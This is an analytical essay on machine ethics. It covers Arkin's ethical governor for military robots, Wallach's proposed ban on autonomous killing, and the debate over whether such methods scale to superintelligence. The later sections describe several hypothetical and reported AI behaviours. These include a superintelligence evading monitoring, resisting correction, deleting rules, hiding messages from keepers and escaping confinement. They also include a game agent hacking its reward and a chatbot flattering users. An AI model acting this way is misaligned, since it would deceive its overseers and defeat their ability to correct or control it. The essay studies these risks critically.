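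By 2026 several bodies were doing parts of the work. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular governance dialogue, which together resemble the global committee's reporting and its forum. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, much as the threshold check would have required. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides legal duties between providers and deployers of AI systems. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

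Many other people were calling for similar things by then, so these resemblances are not evidence that Wallach's proposals led to any of the three. The European law is also stronger on enforcement, the weakest point of his proposals, because the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

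## Machine ethicists' proposals for limiting military robots

Wallach wanted a monitoring body for most autonomous systems and a ban on machines that decide to kill. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, agreed that autonomous machines need ethics but disagreed with him about weapons. Arkin believed that robots with the right software could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that armies using them might kill fewer civilians.

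By 2011, some weapons already chose their own targets. In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, Marchant, Allenby and colleagues (2011) gave the example of the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which can search for, track and fire at a target by itself. They expected more such weapons because radio links fail in battle and people react too slowly to keep up with fast machines.

### Arkin's ethical governor

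Arkin started from how soldiers behave. He often cited a 2006 US Army mental health survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

He had several reasons to expect better of robots. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if this means losing the robot. It feels no fear or anger. It may have better sensors than a person and combine reports from more sources. If it worked alongside soldiers, it could report their crimes, and they might commit fewer in its presence.

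Arkin also hoped robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Scenario fulfilment may have contributed to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This supports Arkin's hope, although the computer did not identify the aircraft as an airliner either.

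His design centred on an "ethical governor", which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it blocks the shot unless the attack passes three checks:

1. No prohibition applies. For example, the target is not a hospital or a person who is surrendering.
2. At least one rule or order requires force against this target.
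3. The expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's military importance. If it isn't, the governor looks for another weapon or aiming point that would do less harm.

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces held their fire on Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated aircraft found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries. Other parts of the design would restrict the robot's weapons after it did more damage than expected, as a stand-in for guilt, and would prompt the operator to accept responsibility before a mission. Arkin described the work as very preliminary in a 2007 report, in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

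The governor can apply a rule about cemeteries if it has a map. Recognising what people are doing is much harder. Marchant and colleagues retold an example from the writer P. W. Singer, in which a bartender points a finger like a gun at a man to scare away his hiccups. An armed sentry robot might take the gesture for a threat and shoot the bartender. The robotics researcher Noel Sharkey doubted that any computer could tell fighters from innocent people at close quarters. The third check also needs somebody to decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth. A government that dislikes the results can leave the governor out.

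### What people thought of robots that kill

The US Army Research Office, which paid for the governor, also paid for an opinion survey. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin asked people online about using human soldiers, robots controlled by soldiers, and autonomous robots in battle. The survey closed in October 2007 with 430 usable responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. The remaining 116 counted as the general public.

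| Share who found it acceptable | Soldier | Robot a soldier controls | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average of six military roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average of situations that involve taking life | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Support for letting an autonomous robot take life was lowest among the general public, at 25%, and reached 44% among people with military experience.

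People answering the question about roles were told to assume that the autonomous robot operated under the same rules of engagement as a soldier, yet only about half accepted it. This is awkward for Arkin, because it suggests that many people would object even to a robot that followed the rules.

Other answers supported his project more. Two thirds of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. But 69% expected robots to make wars easier to start. While 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit of military robots, 67% had significant concerns about risking civilian lives, so many respondents must have given both answers.

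People also spread the blame more widely when no soldier controlled the robot. If a robot controlled by a soldier killed someone by mistake, 89% held the soldier significantly responsible and about 40% the designer. If the robot was autonomous, 77% blamed senior commanders, 71% the designer, 58% politicians and 41% the robot itself.

These figures do not represent any country's population, because Moshkina and Arkin found most participants through robotics newsletters, internet groups and press articles, so people who cared about the subject chose to take part. Of the 268 state politicians emailed in Georgia and Oregon, 13 replied. Another 87 people quit before the end, many when they reached the questions about when soldiers and robots would be acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the results probably overstate support.

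### The Navy-funded report

The US Navy commissioned its own study of the ethics of military robots. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics* for it at California Polytechnic State University, with advice and contributions from Allen and Wallach. One chapter uses the concepts of operational and functional morality from *Moral Machines*.

Lin and colleagues adopted Arkin's standard that engineers need not build a perfectly ethical robot, only one that breaks the laws of war less often than people do. They called this a low standard, given how often soldiers commit crimes, but a very important one to meet. They said they wanted to guide research on military robots without encumbering it. Like the Andersons, they feared a public backlash, and they cited the one against genetically modified food. They were surprised that the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032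 did not contain the word "ethics".

In their report, Lin and colleagues mostly called for more research to clarify the chain of responsibility. They listed the manufacturer, the field commander and even the machine as parties who might answer for unlawful harm, and noted that nobody had tested product liability law on very autonomous robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already argued in 2007 that blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine for a robot's war crime would raise serious difficulties in each case. Lin and colleagues knew his work, so it is disappointing that they did not propose at least a provisional answer for the Navy.

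They were more specific about deployment. Because it was so hard to build a robot that could tell legitimate targets from others, they suggested exploring some limits in the meantime:

- An army could use lethal robots only inside a "kill box", an area that it has marked out for attack.
- Robots could target only other machines or weapons.
- Designers could leave out any means of self-defence, so that a robot would act more cautiously.
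- Robots could carry only non-lethal or less lethal weapons until they had proved reliable.

An inspector could check most of these limits more easily than a robot's judgement, but somebody still has to know that no civilians are sheltering in the kill box. A robot that attacks only tanks will also kill their crews. The last limit is probably the most useful, since it would produce a record of the robot's mistakes before those mistakes killed many people. The Navy would need to publish that record, or let outsiders see it, for anyone else to judge whether the robots were ready.

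### A menu of rules, from military policy to treaty

Arkin and Lin both contributed to the 2011 paper by Marchant and colleagues, whose eleven authors also included a retired brigadier general and a lawyer for the US Navy. With such different authors, the paper sets out the choices rather than recommending a particular rule.

| Option | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| National policy, professional codes and the existing laws of war | They already exist, and the United States generally honours principles such as sparing civilians | They are ambiguous, their legal force is uncertain, and nobody wrote them for robots |
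| A code of conduct | Experts can write it quickly and update it easily, and writing it gets people talking | Nobody can enforce it, and rival codes have no order of priority |
| Regular talks between officials of different countries | They need only a sponsor to start | They seldom produce binding policy and rely on good faith |
| Confidence-building measures, such as sharing technical information or pausing deployment | A country can begin alone | They are usually only a first step |
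| A framework convention, which sets up yearly meetings and adds detailed rules later | It does not threaten wary governments, and it builds trust | It has little or no legal force at first |
| An arms control treaty | It binds its members, and there are many precedents | It is slow to negotiate, countries can refuse to join or can withdraw, and it reaches terrorists only indirectly |

Treaties could also vary in scope. Marchant and colleagues listed treaties that restrict the acquisition, development, testing, deployment, transfer or use of a weapon. The protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, forbids their use and trade but not their development. Negotiators could therefore ban the use of autonomous weapons but allow research on them, roughly the compromise that Arkin's work would have needed.

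Marchant and colleagues thought countries would probably start with soft law, because a treaty might not be practicable in the short term. Their precedent was the guidelines on genetic engineering that scientists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health turned these into firmer rules for researchers it funded. The ozone treaty similarly began as a weak framework and gained strict limits later.

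The Asilomar precedent is a poor model for weapons. It worked partly because a funder could withhold grants from scientists who ignored it. Marchant and Wallach later hoped that insurers, courts and large customers would enforce soft law on AI companies in a similar way. But an army doesn't need liability insurance to fight, and it is the customer for its robots. A code for military robots would be binding mainly if the military adopted it as an order.

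### Wallach's presidential order

Wallach proposed an order. He had attended a 2010 workshop in Berlin held by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small group that Sharkey, Sparrow and two colleagues had founded in 2009. According to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race*, the idea for the order came to him while he was changing planes in Washington and looking across at the Capitol. From February 2012 he circulated a draft among military and government officials.

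In *Terminating the Terminator*, Wallach (2013) publicly called for President Obama to sign an executive order declaring that a deliberate attack by a fully autonomous weapon violates the law of war. Under this principle, a responsible person would have to take part in the decision on any offensive strike that harms a human being. The order would present the principle as already part of international law, so nobody would have to negotiate a new one first. Wallach expected the NATO allies to follow and hoped for a wider agreement after that.

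The order would limit when robots could use weapons. In 2008, Wallach and Allen had thought such a restriction might still be possible. Wallach described the order as less than the absolute ban that Human Rights Watch had called for in November 2012. He told *Yale Scientific* that the order was "small potatoes" beside the international campaign for a ban, but he thought the United States would not join any campaign in which it had no early say.

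The order rested on the claim that autonomous killing is *mala in se*, or evil in itself. Wallach's other examples were rape and the use of biological weapons. In the January article he argued that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the judgement to weigh civilian deaths against a military aim, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible. In his talk that May, he said the weapons were not evil simply because they were machines, and gave three reasons.

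The first was that they are unpredictable. He developed this in a later article, Communications of the ACM's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Armies cannot test a complex weapon in every situation, and each repair or new feature may change its behaviour and require more tests. A weapon that learns in the field may change after its last test. He measured the danger in the usual way:

risk = probability of a failure × harm if it happens

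An autonomous submarine with nuclear missiles is far riskier than a robot with a machine gun if both are equally likely to fail. Wallach therefore thought almost every country could agree to ban such submarines, and that the dispute was over how much further a ban should go.

The second ground was that people cannot fully control such weapons. The US Air Force had begun to describe people as "on the loop", where they watch a machine and can veto its decisions, rather than "in the loop", where they must approve each one. Wallach doubted that a supervisor could keep up as the machines became faster, and a veto is of little use if the machine fires a missile before the supervisor understands the target.

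Wallach's third ground was that it is difficult or impossible to attribute responsibility for what the weapon does. This fits badly with his other proposals. Under the five rules in the same talk, a weapon's designers would stay responsible for its foreseeable effects. *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (The Fiscal Times, 2016) reports that by then he also wanted the presidential order to make designers responsible for what their lethal robots do. If a president can assign responsibility by order, attributing it is not impossible. Wallach could reply that punishing a designer who never intended the killing would often be unjust, which is a better but narrower argument.

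All three grounds also depend on the state of technology and law. A predictable and controllable weapon with a named person responsible would escape Wallach's objections, whereas rape would be no less evil if it were committed more predictably. Wallach partly accepted this, writing that if robots ever became ethical actors that people could hold responsible, we could discuss whether they were still machines. Sparrow later examined the "evil in themselves" claim in *Robots and Respect* and found its foundations weaker than critics of the weapons had sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a prohibition. Wallach's grounds are good reasons for caution now, but they do not establish that such weapons must always be wrong.

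In *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, ICRAC welcomed an expert on moral machines who had publicly opposed autonomous weapons altogether.

### Defining autonomy and checking for it

Wallach and Allen explained why they preferred an order to a treaty in "Framing Robot Arms Control" (2013). The article appeared in a journal issue on military robots edited by ICRAC's four founders, who summarised it in their editorial, *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013). Wallach and Allen argued that building a robot able to act ethically in war was harder than advocates of such robots admitted, and they worried that some governments would accept unethical behaviour in exchange for a military advantage. They would have preferred that no autonomous system start using lethal force, but they saw two main obstacles to a blanket ban.

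A treaty limiting military robots would have to define autonomy, which is difficult. Marchant and colleagues described the four settings of Aegis, the system that controls the weapons on some US warships. In the first, people decide when to fire. In the second, they set the priorities and the computer carries them out. In the third, people are kept informed but the system works without their input, and in the last it does whatever it calculates will save the ship. The definition would have to specify which of these settings count as autonomous. If it covered too much, it would outlaw defences that navies already rely on, and they would refuse to sign.

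Governments can also choose a definition that suits them. Wallach complained in his later article that British diplomats reserved "autonomy" for something close to human abilities, which left every weapon anyone could build outside the ban. He gave the example of a four-legged robot that carries explosives to a military outpost. By the time the robot arrives, the outpost has become a makeshift hospital. The robot needs hardly any intelligence to be dangerous, but a ban that covered it might also cover cruise missiles.

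The other obstacle was verifying what a weapon can do. The difference between a robot that waits for permission and one that does not may be a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. A working paper from ICRAC made the same point about "semi-autonomous" weapons that can already find, track and rank their targets and then wait for a signal. The paper noted that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has room for people.

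Inspectors could enforce only a broad ban, which would have prohibited the remotely piloted drones that the United States was using every week. The narrow ban that Wallach wanted would have allowed those drones, but inspectors could hardly have checked compliance with it.

Wallach and Allen proposed starting with one country's declaration about its own weapons. They drafted several versions of the order and discussed the advantages and disadvantages of each. If other countries copied it, the principle might become part of international law without a long negotiation over inspections. They conceded that the plan centred on the United States and might not stop anyone from developing the weapons.

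The order largely avoids the problem of verification. Other governments would be no better able to check American robots, and a later president could easily revoke it. It could still have done some good, because officers and engineers generally follow lawful orders and a contractor is less likely to build a weapon that its main customer has declared illegal.

### Arkin's reply and the Pentagon's directive

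Arkin thought critics had misunderstood what engineers mean by autonomy. In his view, a person programs the robot in advance and gives it a mission, and the robot, like a soldier, may use force only for that mission. A human being is still in charge at the highest level. He argued in 2013 that there might be a duty to use robots if they could reduce civilian deaths, and that a ban would throw away that chance. He preferred a moratorium until robots could do better than soldiers, and accepted that a ban might be right if they never could.

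Wallach called the idea of more ethical robots highly speculative and said it should not be tested in war. He also said that other governments and armed groups might not program their robots with the same limits as the United States. In his May talk he asked for a neutral party to monitor what robot soldiers were likely to be able to do, which was a sensible request because the Army was paying for much of the research.

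Arkin and Wallach both supported a moratorium. Wallach thought the Pentagon should have announced one lasting five years, though he admitted that nobody expected precise autonomous weapons within that time. They differed mainly over what should end the pause. Arkin wanted evidence that robots break the laws of war less often than soldiers, while Wallach wanted a person to decide on each killing whatever the evidence showed.

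Arkin's test also leaves something out, since the number of civilians who die depends on how much fighting there is:

unlawful deaths = unlawful deaths per engagement × number of engagements

To use invented figures, if soldiers unlawfully kill two civilians in every 1,000 engagements and robots kill one, Arkin's robots would pass his test. But if governments fight three times as often because they don't risk their own soldiers, the robots would kill three civilians in 3,000 engagements, one more than the soldiers would have killed in 1,000. Nobody knows whether robots would increase fighting that much, but most people in Arkin's survey expected them to make wars easier to start.

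On 21 November 2012, nine months after Wallach began to circulate his proposal, US Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed a directive, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", that neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor placed a moratorium on them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. According to the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017), its purposes are to set policy for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons, and to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks.

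The directive requires testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. As the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out, the directive does not define "appropriate". Having a person approve every shot would meet the requirement, and perhaps so would having a person approve a mission and then stop supervising it.

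The directive in some ways provided the oversight that machine ethicists had been asking for. Named officials would examine each weapon before it was used and could refuse to approve it, a power that Wallach's monitoring body lacked. But these officials worked for the organisation that wanted the weapons, and Wallach read the directive as a plea to let the military regulate itself. He doubted the promise of full testing because Defense Secretary Robert Gates had sent new drones to Iraq and Afghanistan before their tests were complete. He also pointed out that American safeguards would not restrain other countries and might encourage them to build their own autonomous weapons.

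Others favored a gradual approach. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Anderson and Waxman argued that a ban might prevent forms of automation that would make attacks more precise and spare civilians. They wanted codes of conduct to develop from the existing laws of war, much as Marchant and colleagues had expected.

No president signed Wallach's order. He was still asking for it in February 2016, while governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement.

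## The dispute over whether machine ethics could scale to superintelligence

Machine ethicists were mostly thinking of reminder robots, driverless cars and armed drones. Between 2009 and 2014, several writers close to the Singularity Institute argued that methods suited to these machines would fail in a superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than any human. Wallach and Allen answered that nobody yet knew how to build one, so detailed plans for its ethics were mostly speculation.

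### What machine ethics took for granted

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, pointed out that machine ethicists typically assumed that machines would be more capable than existing ones but less capable than people, that engineers would develop them step by step, and that they would operate within a human society. Shulman and his co-authors accepted that this described the near future well. But the assumptions made the problem much easier and might not hold for a machine with human-level or greater abilities. Because such a machine could have very large effects, they thought research on it should start early.

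People can correct a machine that has bad goals if its abilities are limited. For example, a nurse can switch off a care robot. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argued in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment, so people might not get a second chance to correct its goals.

Step-by-step development gives engineers time to find mistakes while they are small. A machine able to redesign itself might go through many versions without anyone testing each one. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of generations. If each redesign has the same independent chance of leaving the goals intact, then

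chance that the goals survive = (chance per redesign)^(number of redesigns)

If a machine's goals had a 99.9% chance of surviving each redesign, an invented figure, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. The real chance could be higher, because a machine has a reason to protect its goals. Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he could foresee what he would do after taking it. A machine with bad goals would protect them for the same reason.

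Living in a human society gives a machine reasons to behave well even if it cares nothing for people. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that if robots obey the law and get what they want by trade, people needn't care much what they want. He thought this could continue after robots far surpassed people, provided they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox agreed only about early robots. They argued that a superintelligence would need nothing people could offer, and that the law would do little to restrain a single machine more powerful than the whole state. Their answer is strong if there is one such machine but weaker if there are many of roughly equal power, which is the case Hanson had in mind.

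### A machine that maximises pleasure

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked what would happen if a very powerful machine followed a moral theory. They imagined an enormously powerful genie that takes its instructions literally. It announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told.

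"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012) calls a superintelligent machine a "machine superoptimizer" because people associate intelligence with traits such as honesty and modesty. The term means a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

Their main example was a machine that maximises pleasure. The Andersons' 2005 utilitarian program can show how such a machine goes wrong. A superoptimizer could apply that program's formula, intensity × duration × probability, to plans that no care robot could carry out. The figures here are invented, and a plan that fails scores zero.

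| Plan | Minds | Intensity | Probability | Total for one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure diseases and end poverty | 8 billion | 1 | 0.9 | 7.2 billion |
| Alter every brain so that lying still is as pleasant as possible | 8 billion | 2 | 0.9 | 14.4 billion |
| Use the planet's resources to run tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience | 8 trillion | 2 | 0.5 | 8 trillion |

The machine chooses the digital minds. It would still choose them if the plan had one chance in a thousand of working, since the expected total would be 16 billion. The arithmetic is correct, and the theory ranks these plans just as it would rank a care robot's options. The care robot seems safe partly because it cannot take any of the actions in the last two rows.

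A programmer might try to rule out the digital minds by defining pleasure as something in the human brain. Muehlhauser and Helm cited research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine told to maximise this gloss could follow the plan in the second row and add it to a single experience that is easy to provide, such as lying on the ground.

They applied the same test to other theories. A machine told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. A machine told to satisfy human desires would often face conflicts between different people's desires, and might find it easier to change the desires than to satisfy them.

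They thought rules would do no better. If programmers add a rule separate from the machine's goals, the rule is an obstacle, and a clever machine could delete it or build another machine without it. If programmers make the rule one of the goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human" precisely enough to leave no gaps, because the machine will exploit any that remain.

Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected learning from cases, the method of several machine ethicists, including Rzepka and Araki. They retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well, but then someone noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise shadows. Nobody seems to have traced this story to a documented experiment, but learning programs do make this kind of mistake.

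Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged that the case against machine ethics was incomplete. They listed 13 moral theories that they had no space to examine and invited readers to test them. The list included the scheme of several duties that the Andersons used, perhaps the field's best-known working method. That scheme might do somewhat better than maximising pleasure, because a duty to respect autonomy counts against altering people's brains without consent. But a powerful machine could look for ways to make people consent, and somebody would still have to define autonomy.

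In *Which consequentialism?*, another paper from the same conference, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) had examined how many questions remain open in theories that judge actions by their results. For example, such a theory may call for the greatest total happiness or the highest average, and the choice determines whether to create more people. A human utilitarian can live without settling this question, but a machine designed to carry out the theory needs an answer. Shulman and his colleagues concluded that machine ethicists would have to draw on moral psychology.

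Muehlhauser and Helm thought people were poor judges of what they want. They cited an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

For this reason, Muehlhauser and Helm favoured giving a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wished to have, rather than having it act on their present desires. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this, called "coherent extrapolated volition", in 2004. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they did not know how to calculate such values, or whether different people's values would converge. They still called the project machine ethics, and quoted Moor's advice that "more powerful machines need more powerful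 machine ethics".

### Safety engineering instead

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013). He thought it was misguided to let machines make ethical decisions, and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while they improved themselves.

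Yampolskiy and Fox complained that most papers in machine ethics merely argued over which school of human ethics to put into a machine. They also objected that a machine could pass the Moral Turing Test by predicting what people would say about a moral question, which would not show that it would act on the answer. They wanted machines that were stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than machines that deliberated about right and wrong and reached uncertain conclusions.

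Until such machines existed, they suggested confining an AI and asking it only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, exactly one of which works, and each takes three years to develop and test. If the scientist picks one at random, the expected wait is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 years

Researchers could ask a confined AI which of two cures to pursue first. The wait for a cure would be three years if the advice was good and six if it was bad. The AI could not use either cure to escape, because people designed both, and a one-word answer would leave it little room to hide a message. Yampolskiy and Fox considered confinement a stopgap, because a superintelligence might persuade its keepers to release it or find a physical route out that nobody had thought of.

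In criticizing machine ethics, Yampolskiy and Fox compared the young field's modest prototypes with a discipline they preferred, whose central method did not yet exist. They conceded that nobody could yet prove a machine would keep its goals, and that a single bug could invalidate a guarantee. They also cited Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of formal proof cannot establish in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine may need that assurance before it can approve a successor that reasons the same way.

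A proof of safety would also need a definition of safety. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a goal system that covered the whole range of human values, which brings back the question of which values to build in. So Yampolskiy's safety engineering could replace some methods of machine ethics, but it would still need ethics.

Others in the Friendly AI circle were readier to combine the two. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared a toaster with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A toaster's designer can picture everything it is supposed to do. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that its moves would tend towards winning, but they could not predict the moves themselves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that the designers of a general AI would similarly have to verify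 what it was trying to do, and that engineers would have to treat ethical thinking as part of their subject. Wallach and Allen could have agreed with much of this, since their functional morality is also meant for situations that designers cannot foresee. Boyles (2018), in *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, noted that a number of AI researchers had turned to artificial moral agents in the hope that human values would survive a singularity.

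### The machine ethicists' reply

*Moral Machines* discussed the singularity in the first part of its last chapter. Wallach and Allen noted that Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec expected computers with human-level intelligence between about 2020 and 2050. These forecasts relied on the theory that the mind is a kind of computation, and on computing power continuing to grow at its past rate. Wallach and Allen thought writers had already given such scenarios plenty of attention. They wrote that work on how to build moral decision-making into machines was "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the amount of speculation.

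In the talk where he read from the chapter, Wallach twice asked how we would get "from here to there". In his introduction to an issue of Philosophy Now on the subject, he wrote that for the foreseeable future machine morality would mainly be about making autonomous systems safe and having their actions reflect human values. On that description, his aim was almost the same as that of the Friendly AI researchers, but he had much less capable machines in mind.

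*Book review*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, called *Moral Machines* complacent about superhuman AI. The book mentions an argument that any AI would value people because their diverse ideas would help it search for new ones. The reviewer asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more diverse. In Muehlhauser and Helm's later examples, the machine likewise pursues something good by a method nobody wanted. Wallach and Allen had also wondered whether advocates of Friendly AI were trying to calm fears about AI. The reviewer objected that, in the reviewer's experience, these advocates consistently tried to make AI researchers more worried.

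In his 2011 essay, Allen said he was sceptical about the singularity, and thought Friendly AI would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts. He criticised extrapolating from the doubling of computing power every 18 months, a rate that would multiply it about a million times in thirty years. The extra power helps only if somebody knows how to turn it into intelligence. Allen also doubted that intelligence was fundamentally computation. He believed that several newer approaches in brain and cognitive science, which study how a creature's body and surroundings shape its behaviour, had shown that manipulating abstract symbols was not enough for flexible intelligence.

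He still saw reason for concern, because the same approaches were producing better simulations of intelligent agents, which would increasingly control machines in the real world. In *Moral Machines*, he and Wallach had similarly predicted that robots would not attempt a global takeover any time soon, but observed that robots were already causing harm.

Allen and Wallach answered the charge of neglect in their 2011 chapter on criticisms of the book. They placed machine ethics between the conservative expectations of most computer scientists and the radical expectations of people who thought superhuman machines would arrive soon. They agreed that a way to keep an advanced AI's goals stable would be obviously valuable for artificial moral agents, but asked whether Yudkowsky or anyone else would find one, and what other technical thresholds engineers would have to cross before they could use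 it. They made a similar point about machine learning. Everyone agreed it would help machines acquire moral skills, but Allen and Wallach considered it speculative to discuss how to apply sophisticated methods before those methods existed. They encouraged the two groups to collaborate.

This courteous answer was fair about applications, since engineers can't install a method that nobody has invented, but it does not explain why people should wait to look for one. Shulman and colleagues had asked for early research because the stakes were high, whether or not the machines were near. Wallach and Allen used a similar argument when they urged engineers to think about moral machines before the technology became entrenched. In 2008, they had also called teaching robots like children "promising", although it depended on breakthroughs.

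A better defence would have been that experience with weaker machines is the best way to learn about stronger ones. Researchers could build an AI well below human level, see how its goals work, and redesign it. The usual objection is that some lessons would not carry over, and that a clever enough machine might deceive the people studying it. Neither side could settle this in 2011 because no such machine existed.

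Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, disputed the disaster scenarios themselves. He argued that it was logically incoherent to imagine a highly intelligent machine that is programmed to be friendly but does dreadful things to people in the name of friendliness, because such a machine would notice the contradiction in its design and correct it. Muehlhauser and Helm could answer that a machine may fully understand what its programmers intended and still have no reason to do it.

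### What learning systems have shown since

Muehlhauser and Helm argued that if a machine is powerful enough and takes its goal literally, the results will be bad, whenever it is built. Calling the problem urgent required a forecast of when such machines would arrive. Allen and Wallach's reply also depended on such a forecast, because it is sensible to put off a problem only if there will be time to address it later.

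The sceptics judged the timing badly. In the discussion below his essay, Allen used the board game Go as an example of subtle judgement. The best programs then played like strong amateurs, and he called it an open question whether available methods could match the best human players. Less than five years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Allen and Wallach's *Wise machines?* described computers as still quite limited beside people, despite their victories in well-publicised contests. That was accurate at the time, but by 2026, within the range of dates that Kurzweil and Moravec had given, general-purpose AI systems could do a large share of skilled people's intellectual work.

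Small-scale experiments have supported the worry that machines would pursue their goals too literally. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing computer game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and hit other boats, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

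Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and usually interpret requests as people intend them. A modern chatbot asked how to make people happy will not recommend rewiring their brains, so Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie is a poor description of it. This partly supports Loosemore. But Yampolskiy and Fox's distinction between predicting moral answers and acting on them has become more important, since a model can predict the right answer and still have learned to do something else.

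In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that its training had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. The model's training text presumably included plenty of warnings about flatterers, but its training still pushed it towards pleasing people.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, after users complained. Correction should work this way under the assumptions Shulman and colleagues attributed to machine ethics. The company was developing its model in steps, people could see what was wrong, and the model could not prevent its withdrawal. Up to 2026, the most capable systems had mostly reached the public in this way, which favours the machine ethicists' approach more than the Friendly AI writers might have expected. But users can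 easily notice flattery, whereas a fault that a model could hide, or that appeared only when the model had a great deal of power, would be much harder to catch. Companies also now use AI systems to help build their successors.

Neither side anticipated that developers would shape these systems with a combination of examples, human ratings and written principles. Muehlhauser and Helm held that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe, but the leading models are neural networks whose goals nobody has written down as a formula. Nobody has produced the proof of safety that Yampolskiy asked for, either. The developers' approach is closest to the mixture of bottom-up learning and top-down rules that Wallach had expected, though it does not yet make the models reliably good.

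### Who would supervise the builders

Most of the exchange was about the machine's goals. Muehlhauser and Helm asked whose values a machine should extrapolate, but they listed the question as one for neuroscientists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers. It is at least as much a question for voters and governments. Friendly AI researchers had little hope of a treaty restricting AI, because AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gave would tempt countries to cheat. If they were right, whoever built the first superintelligence would choose its values, and the rest of the world would have to trust them. Allen and Wallach's reply on Friendly AI did not mention supervision.

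Hibbard was an early exception. He wanted a political movement to regulate intelligent machines because he feared they would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among people, which he thought social equality depended on. He argued that people could choose the motives of machines, even though they had to live with the competitive motives evolution gave them.

Yampolskiy and Fox made the most specific proposal. They wanted review boards for AI research, like those that review medical research. A team of AI experts with training in the ethics of advanced AI would examine each research proposal and decide whether it might lead to a general AI. If so, the board would supervise the work, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely. Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that medical and social research boards had limited formal power to enforce their decisions, but thought these boards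 had still managed to regulate how scientists experiment.

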